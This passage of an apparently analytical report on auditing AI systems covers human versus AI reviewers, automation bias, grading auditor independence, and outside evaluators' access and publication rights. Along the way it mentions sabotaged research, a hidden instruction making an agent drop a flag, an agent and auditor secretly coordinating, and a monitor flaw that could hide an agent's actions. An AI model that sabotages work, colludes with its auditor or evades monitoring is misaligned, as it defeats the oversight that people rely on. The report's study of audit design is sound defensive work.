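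Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. In the example, Rogan–Gladen is even less precise than people's labels alone, because it divides by the difference between recall and the false-flag rate (here 60% − 3.3%, or about 0.57), which magnifies any sampling error. With very few labels, it can give an impossible rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a model to judge whether recommended products existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the judge's error rate on products that did not exist was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

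Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the labelled sample contains a different share of faults from the real work. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied this share and found that Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points, while a competing method was off by up to 14 points. Testers can therefore measure recall on a set with many planted faults, provided the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones.

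Using labels from one system to correct another's results is risky. In a preprint, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large mark two models' answers to biology questions. The difference between the judge's hit rate and its false-alarm rate was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's, barely better than guessing. A correction that shared labels between the two models ranked the less accurate one higher with high confidence. The same problem could arise if an auditor misses more faults in a related system than in an unrelated one, so the labeled sample should come from the system being audited.

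*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to ranked lists such as search results, where people label individual documents but the score applies to a whole query. It tests the method on a public benchmark and in a live comparison of two versions of a product.

Both corrections estimate the number of faults but do not show which items contain them, so the missed faults remain in the work. Both also rely on people's labels being correct, so if reviewers overlook the same faults as the auditor, the corrected figure will still be too low.

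### What people notice that models miss

Human reviewers seem to differ more than AI reviewers in what they notice. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The reviews came from the journals' human reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Two AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped by 21% on average, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. The instructions limited each AI reviewer to five criticisms, which may explain some of the difference by leading them all to the most prominent issues.

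The AI reviewers did at least as well as the human reviewers overall. The scientists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms concerned issues that no human reviewer had raised. Human checks are therefore useful mainly because people have different weaknesses from AI reviewers, even where people are less accurate. Because the human reviewers' criticisms overlapped little, one person's list of faults is a poor standard to grade against, and two people should check at least part of the sample separately.

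*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) found a larger gap in reviews of instruction files, which tell AI coding agents how to work on a project. Human reviewers had raised 1,912 concerns about 446 proposed changes. Three AI reviewers were given the same changes and the full project. Each raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of these concerns, and together they raised 6.9%. For 77.8% of the changes, none of the three raised any of the human reviewers' concerns. About a quarter of the human reviewers' comments were about something missing from the file, compared with 5.4% of the AI reviewers' comments. The AI reviewers commented more on formatting.

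This comparison started from what people had found, so it can't show how much people missed. Many of the concerns were also matters of judgement, such as whether a rule should exist. An auditor looking for bugs might do better. But if an audit depends on noticing omissions, the results are a strong reason to include people.

### Reviewers who see the model's verdict

A person's judgement is no longer independent if they defer to the auditor's. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, studies of aviation and monitoring tasks found that people both followed incorrect advice and overlooked problems that the system had failed to flag. Overlooking unflagged problems is the more dangerous mistake when people check results in which the auditor found nothing wrong.

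Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, showed radiologists chest X-rays with results that supposedly came from an AI system. In four cases, the result was "normal" although the patient had lung cancer. The radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers when they had no AI result and between 20.7% and 33.0% when they saw the false result. Only five radiologists contributed data, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the increase was statistically significant in all three versions of the experiment. They also cite an earlier mammogram study in which readers recognised 46% of a set of cancers without computer assistance, while readers given computer output that missed these cancers recognised only 21%.

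Experience makes people less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions, but may not fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with simulated AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings strongly influenced inexperienced readers, while very experienced readers rated the same number of scans as unremarkable with and without the false findings. That study had nine readers, and it tested false alarms, so it does not show whether experts also resist AI reports that wrongly call a scan clear.

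Reviewers who follow the auditor's judgments also make the auditor look more accurate than it is. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Some worked without help, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama. The majority's labels included 40% of GPT-4's suggestions when people had not seen them, and 81% to 87% when they had. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent this.

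Schroeder and colleagues then used the human labels to evaluate GPT-4. Its labels were the same in each comparison, but its average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. People who saw the suggestions felt more confident but did not work faster. The participants were crowdworkers doing a subjective task, so experts who check for definite faults may be less suggestible.

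Even a moderate effect would distort a statistical correction. In the earlier example, people found 20 faults among the 455 items that the auditor had passed. If the clean verdicts had led them to overlook 15 of those faults, they would have counted 35 faults in the whole sample. Prediction-powered inference would then have given a fault rate of 6% instead of 9%, moving the estimate in the wrong direction.

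### Blind review

In a blind review, people label each item without seeing the auditor's verdict. For *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 judged about 143,600 claims that models had made about users. A person then labelled 400 of them, drawn at random from different categories. The labelling page showed the material the judge had seen, but hid the judge's verdict and reasoning, as well as the name of the model under test. The claims were in random order, so their position gave no clue to the verdict.

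The labelling form in the study of invented products showed the judge's verdict next to each item, and the study acknowledges that this pulls labels towards the judge.

Even when the verdict is hidden, reviewers can guess it if they know the sample contains only items that every auditor passed. The tester should mix in flagged items and not tell reviewers the proportions. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used 50 items that the judge had passed and 50 that it had failed, and people agreed with the judge on 91% of the 100. If the judge usually passes items, an even split overrepresents the items it failed, so the tester has to weight the results before estimating a fault rate.

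After the blind review, reviewers can read the auditor's report and add any findings they now accept. These additions can help fix the work, but estimates of the auditor's recall should use only the findings recorded before reviewers read the report, because the report influenced the later ones.

### How well people do with an AI-written audit

In a November 2026 preprint, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues tested people on much harder work. They had a researcher carry out ten AI safety projects honestly and also produce twelve sabotaged versions meant to reach a wrong conclusion. Twenty-five people with varying experience made 104 audits. They spent up to 90 minutes on each and knew that the chance of sabotage was 50%. They had the full research record and two audits written by Claude Opus 4.8, and they could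 also use AI assistants and run their own experiments.

The auditors did little better than chance. After 90 minutes, their median estimate of the probability of sabotage was 54% for the sabotaged projects and 40% for the honest ones. If we picked one audit of each kind at random, the sabotaged project would have the higher estimate 59% of the time (95% interval 37% to 77%), compared with 50% for guessing. The auditors also had five guesses at what was wrong with each project, and they fully identified 17% of the planted problems they encountered and partly identified another 9%.

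The best AI models, working alone, probably did better than people, even though the models couldn't run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the problems, and its estimates ranked a sabotaged project above an honest one 73% of the time. However, the 95% intervals for the differences between people and the best models include zero.

People and models still found partly different problems. People fully identified one problem that no model found even in part, and GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two that no person had found. But when Shenoy and colleagues pooled every report by people and models, 13 of the 33 problems had not been fully identified. Adding people to an audit therefore doesn't guarantee that someone will notice what the models missed.

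Every auditor received the AI-written audits, so the study can't show whether these helped people or misled them. One person created all the sabotage and tried to hide it, which probably made it harder to find than ordinary mistakes. But a much larger share of the projects that real auditors check would be honest. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of projects were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of the audits that put the probability of sabotage at 50% or more would be of sabotaged projects.

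### Cost, and work that is hard for people to judge

Scientists in the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms, nearly ten minutes each. At that rate, a sample of 300 would take about 48 hours. Reviewing 300 research projects at 90 minutes each would take 450 hours. If reviewers noticed only 17% of faults and found none in a sample of 300, the upper limit on the fault rate would still be nearly 6%, compared with 1% for perfect reviewers.

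Few audits have that much expert time. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days on seven questions agreed in advance, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

AI assistance can help people check items faster, but they may miss more faults. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the average reading time from 21 to 13 seconds. Radiologists raised fewer false alarms, but the share of cancers they detected also fell by 7%. Prediction-powered inference is a safer way to save labour because people label fewer items and don't see the auditor's verdicts.

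When work is too long to judge as a whole, people can check parts of it. A reviewer may be unable to assess a research project in 90 minutes but able to decide whether one criticism of it is correct. Checking individual criticisms is a practical way to confirm an auditor's findings, but it does not reveal what the auditor left out. Splitting the work can also hide faults that involve several parts, such as the mismatched field names that Calboreanu's auditor missed until it read several files together. Some reviewers should therefore get complete pieces of work, even if that means sampling fewer of them.

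Having several people audit the same work helps too. Shenoy and colleagues scored audits, giving half credit for partial identification. One person's audit scored 21.9% on average, the best findings from two audits scored 33.9%, and the best findings from all of a project's audits (three to six per project) scored 47.0%. The combined scores assume that someone can pick the correct findings out of the reports, which people often failed to do even with their own. Some auditors listed the right explanation but gave it a low probability and listed wrong ones beside it.

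Shenoy and colleagues suggest that auditors with more research experience might do significantly better, and that people need tools to show which parts of a long record deserve attention. They also see promise in running many AI audits, since expert time doesn't have to grow with the number of audits. But a tool that selects what people read can direct them away from the errors that AI auditors also miss, and relying on more AI audits brings back the shared blind spots that the human sample was meant to address. Part of the human sample should therefore be drawn at random, with no model influencing the selection.

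If reviewers find few of the planted faults, the audit report should state what share they found and the resulting upper limit, and should not present their approval as confirmation that the work is sound. Outside experts who challenge the findings may notice more.

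## Publishing the audit and letting outsiders challenge it

People who took no part in an audit may find faults that everyone involved missed. To check the audit, they need a report that shows what the auditors did, not just the conclusion that the system is sound.

### What the report should disclose

| What to publish | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|
| Exact versions and settings of the auditor models and the audited system | Repeat the audit |
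| What each auditor shares with the audited system | Look for faults that the shared parts could hide |
| Prompts, tools and specification | Spot an instruction that led the auditors to ignore something |
| Transcripts, including those in which the auditors found nothing | Search them for missed faults |
| Recall and false-flag rate for each class of planted fault | See which classes the auditors tend to miss |
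| What nobody examined, and why | Start with those parts |
| Who paid for the audit, and what they removed from the report | Judge how much could be missing |

Ghanem and Al-Bander include most of these items in their audit protocol. They want the report to describe the software that actually ran, because a product's name and version can mislead. They cite a package of safety filters that shipped with most of its rules unloaded and gave no warning. A report that listed only the package's name would have credited the system with protection it didn't have.

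Anyone who wants to repeat an audit needs to know which harness the auditors used, as well as which model. The harness is the surrounding software that supplies tools and keeps track of information, and OpenAI points out that an AI agent's performance also depends on it. The same auditor model could find different faults in a different harness.

Ghanem and Al-Bander ask that audit reports show what the auditors didn't examine. For every record that supports a conclusion, the report should state whether the auditor read the whole record, which larger set it came from, and what the auditors excluded from that set and why. Without these facts, the record can support conclusions only about the part the auditor read. A named person with the authority to withhold the final opinion must also sign it. AI models may gather evidence but may not issue the opinion.

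Outsiders also need to know how much access the auditors had. Goyal and colleagues mention a proposal by Staufer and colleagues for "audit cards", which would record this in a standard form.

### Grading the auditor's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every report grade the audit from 0 to 3 in three respects:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What it shares with the audited system | Who could have altered the records unnoticed |
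|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited system or its operators | The same model family and version, prompts, safety filters, tools and hosting | Anyone, including the audited system |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation and reporting line | Tools, safety filters or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the model's provider |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud provider | Only a provider that fabricated them from the start |
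| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, that appoints and pays the auditor and can enforce access | No trained component, and it has its own route to the data | Only someone who broke the protected hardware or its equivalent |

If either system's lineage is undisclosed, the grade for shared components can be at most 1. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator would score 3 for control, but if it used the audited system's model and relied on that system's account of its actions, its overall grade would be 0.

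The argument for taking the lowest grade is that a single weakness can produce an undeserved good result. An auditor under the company's control can approve anything, a closely related auditor can miss what the system missed, and altered records can support any conclusion. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's mathematical model of audits, averaging the grades overstated the worst-case detection rate for 92.2% of the 64 possible combinations of grades, compared with 26.6% for taking the lowest.

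The scale is imprecise about shared components. The definition of grade 0 requires the same family and version, but Ghanem and Al-Bander also give a 0 to any auditor from the audited system's family. The judge in Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 5 was a different Claude model, so it could score 0 or 1. Grade 2 also covers very different amounts of overlap, since using an auditor from a different developer reduced error correlation in some studies and made almost no difference in others. A report should give the measured joint miss rate as well as the grade.

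### The invoice example

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the grades to the invoice-checking agent described at the start, comparing two audits of it. In the first, the company's own audit team uses a second agent from the same model family and relies on ordinary logs. In the second, an outside firm uses another developer's model, a program that matches the documents, and records that reveal tampering. The invoice-checking agent misses some faults, and the table shows what share of them each audit would find and report.

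| Fault | Internal audit, same family (grades 1, 0, 1) | External audit, different systems (grades 2, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction makes the agent drop a flag | 5.9% | 77.3% |
| A duplicate invoice has altered payee details | 5.9% | 90.0% |
| An operator rewrites the log afterwards | 0% | 90.0% |
| The agent and the auditor secretly coordinate | 0% | 77.3% |

These percentages follow from assumptions, not from observed audits. Each agent misses 10% of faults. In the internal audit, 90% of the second agent's misses share a cause with the first agent's, so the second agent catches only 9.9% of what the first missed. The team reports 60% of those catches, or 5.9% of the first agent's misses. In the external audit, 5% of the auditor's misses share a cause with the first agent's, so the auditor catches 85.9% of what the first agent missed. The firm reports 90% of those catches,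 or 77.3% of the first agent's misses. The two zeros come from a separate rule that an audit cannot find a fault if someone could have erased the evidence.

The results depend heavily on the assumptions. When Ghanem and Al-Bander varied the common-cause share from 80% to 95% and the team's reporting rate from 40% to 80%, the internal audit's figure, originally 5.9%, ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. Even 80% may be too high, since Kohli found errors only slightly more correlated within model families than across them. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume a share of 46% for an auditor from a different developer. If the share within a family were also 46%, the internal audit would report 30.6% of the hidden-instruction faults.

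The external audit's 5% share is also optimistic for these faults, because the matching program does not check for hidden instructions. If that share is also 46%, the external audit reports 45.8%. The entire difference between 30.6% and 45.8% then comes from the assumption that an outside firm reports more of what it finds.

This affects the choice between hiring an outside firm and using a different model. With the original assumptions, an internal team that uses different systems reports 51.6% of the hidden-instruction faults, while an outside firm that uses systems from the audited system's family reports 8.9%. With a 46% share in both cases, the outside firm reports more, 45.8% against 30.6%. The example shows which quantities to measure, but not which audit to buy. It also leaves out false flags and any checks by the human auditors themselves.

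The audit report should publish all three grades, because the overall grade can hide important differences. An internal team with different systems and secure records gets an overall 1, and so does a regulator's auditor with different systems and ordinary logs. In the model, the internal team finds and reports at least half of every kind of fault, while the regulator's auditor finds none of the rewritten logs. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest at least 2 on all three grades for high-risk systems, but call their thresholds placeholders until someone has measured how well such audits work.

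### What laws and standards require

Ghanem and Al-Bander say that the main rules cover who controls the auditor, but that none addresses whether the auditor and the audited system use related models.

Under the EU's AI Act, either the provider or an outside organisation called a notified body assesses a high-risk system. The Act also requires automatic logs, but the logs don't have to reveal tampering. An amendment adopted in June 2026 postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 international standard, requires organisations that certify how companies manage AI to be impartial.

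The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published in September 2026, recommends that public bodies assessing their own systems include testing by people from outside the project team. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that a body could follow this advice and lower its recorded risk even if the testers used a model from the same family as the audited system.

New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, and its definition of an independent auditor also concerns only control. California passed two laws on AI auditors in 2026. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, one provides for standards for independent verification organisations and the other creates a registry of evaluators. The article discusses conflicts of interest but mentions no rule about which models evaluators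 may use. The governor also asked a group of experts to advise on what counts as an adequate audit, and they could recommend such a rule.

Voluntary commitments are vaguer. The White House accord that AI executives signed in September 2026 calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how to do it, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

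### How outsiders can challenge an audit

A right of reply lets the developer correct mistakes before the auditors publish. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, gave OpenAI this opportunity after investigating the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. In response to OpenAI's comments, they revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. OpenAI also redacted non-public information. The two nonprofits told Reuters that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings.

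But they also acknowledged that concern about deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and edited the report. Publishing the developer's reply as a separate document would let readers see what the developer had disputed. As an opinion article in Financial Express argues, a company should be free to correct facts and supply evidence, but a dispute over wording should not stop the auditors from publishing a finding.

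An independent re-run can reveal errors in the audit itself. Ghanem and Al-Bander published the code for their calculations, which reproduces every number in under two minutes. Taiko Toeda objected to their claim about large panels based on such a re-run, so they changed the claim. A company called Certisyn then applied the grades to its own records, and its experience with incomplete readings led Ghanem and Al-Bander to add the rule about declaring what each record covers.

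Certisyn also lets anyone repeat a sample of its checks with a single command. When Certisyn tested its own checking tool on 60 sound cases, the tool raised no false flags. This is encouraging, but 60 cases are too few to rule out a false-flag rate of up to about 5%.

Repeating an audit of a commercial AI model is harder, because outsiders may not have the same access. During the Hugging Face investigation, for example, the investigators couldn't query the main model involved. Goyal and colleagues tested when more data and computing power can make up for limited access. In one task, where auditors estimated how differently small classifiers treated two groups of people, extra data and computing power helped more than access to the classifiers' internal computations. But internal access was decisive in another task, where auditors had to detect when a developer had reported a model's response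 to a different input from the one they had asked about. Outsiders with only public access can therefore repeat some audits, but they may not notice if the developer has manipulated the evidence.

Rewards give outsiders a reason to look for faults that the auditors missed. In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes to members of the public who found new vulnerabilities in two models it had released for anyone to download. Weedon objected in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (2025) that it was unclear which vulnerabilities OpenAI already knew about. The organiser of such a contest should publish the audit's findings first, because participants may otherwise waste time on known faults.

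In the public contest on Ethereum software that Kamba and Sannai entered, most of their system's valid findings came from checking whether a flaw in one program also occurred in others. A contest organiser can encourage such checks by paying for each affected program.

A channel for reporting flaws remains open after a contest or audit ends. In its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, as it stood in 2023, OpenAI promised legal protection to people who looked for security flaws in good faith. They were not paid, and they had to keep their findings confidential until OpenAI allowed publication, which it aimed to do within 90 days. A similar policy for audits could cover any fault the audit missed, not just security flaws.

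Outside testers have found flaws that AI-based protections missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then combined them with a method for manipulating the AI agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time, despite several AI-based protections. OpenAI says this collaboration helped improve its products' security. However, CAISI had early access as OpenAI's partner, so members of the public might not have found the same flaws.

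### The dispute over who decides what to publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI called for "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies worried that evaluators working inside their offices could take trade secrets to competitors.

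Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said its previous evaluators controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

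Anthropic's terms for new evaluators fall short of Amodei's statement, because a right to approve a report is also a right to block it. OpenAI's description did not match a recent case either. METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents between 21 July and 11 August. According to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* in The Straits Times, they gave OpenAI a 61-page report but published only a broad summary, and could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected the safeguards in use, but the evaluators had not verified this, and outsiders couldn't do so without the full report.

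Companies had controlled disclosure before. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR first wrote a private report for each participating company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could include in the public version.

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, planned to have six people inside OpenAI for four months and to publish two reports. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work is essential. According to terms quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how a redaction affects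 its conclusions.

Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal, so readers can learn that evidence is missing even if they can't see it.

Two of the other assessments directly target blind spots. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for bad behaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

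Critics argued that the access was much narrower than the "employee-like access" OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read internal messages. She added that employees help evaluators notice what they have overlooked. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such assessments, that evaluators could ask to speak to more employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

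### Limits of outside challenge

Some findings are too dangerous to publish in full. A detailed account of how to evade a monitoring system would help attackers until the developer fixes the flaw, and perhaps afterwards if other systems share it. Auditors can publish the type of fault and how serious it is, give the full evidence to a few outside experts, and release more after the repair. The opinion article in Financial Express suggests that an independent security expert, not the company, should decide what to withhold. The public version would still state the conclusion, the reasons for redactions and any major disagreement.

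If testers publish every planted fault, developers could train later models on them. Those models might then pass the same test without becoming any better at finding similar faults. Testers can instead publish some of the planted faults and keep the rest secret for the next audit.

Inviting anyone to report faults may attract more reports than people can read, especially now that AI models can write them in large numbers. In the Ethereum contest, Kamba and Sannai's system produced more than twice as many rejected reports as valid ones. At ten minutes each, 1,000 reports would take people about 167 hours to assess.

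Requiring an example that a program can run would remove many false reports. In one of Dong's experiments, an auditor model flagged 20 correct programs. For nine of them, it gave no usable input, and for another nine, the program produced the correct result on the suggested input. An automatic check would have left only two for a person to read. But this rule would also exclude faults that no simple program can demonstrate, such as a misleading explanation, so these need a separate route to a human reviewer.

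Being paid by the company they audit can discourage evaluators from reporting what they find. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had admitted to being careful because they wanted companies to invite them back. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy researcher Scholl compares these evaluators to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities and could go to a more lenient competitor if they disliked the rating. The government had certified those agencies, so Scholl doubts that licensing AI auditors would prevent the same problem.

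Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic will directly fund its first embedded evaluator, Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. In an open letter, evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

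Companies and governments could instead pay into a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Developers would then no longer pay evaluators directly, but they could still reward lenient ones with better access. The Hugging Face investigators were concerned about discouraging future invitations, which suggests that the need for access can influence a report even without payment.

Outsiders may use the same models as the original auditors. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The investigators' report acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident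 or missing important details.

A hundred outsiders who ran the original auditor model on the published transcripts would mostly repeat its systematic misses. Challengers should disclose which models they used so that the organiser does not count their agreement as a hundred independent confirmations. The organiser could also offer larger rewards for faults that the original auditor model still misses when rerun on the same transcripts.
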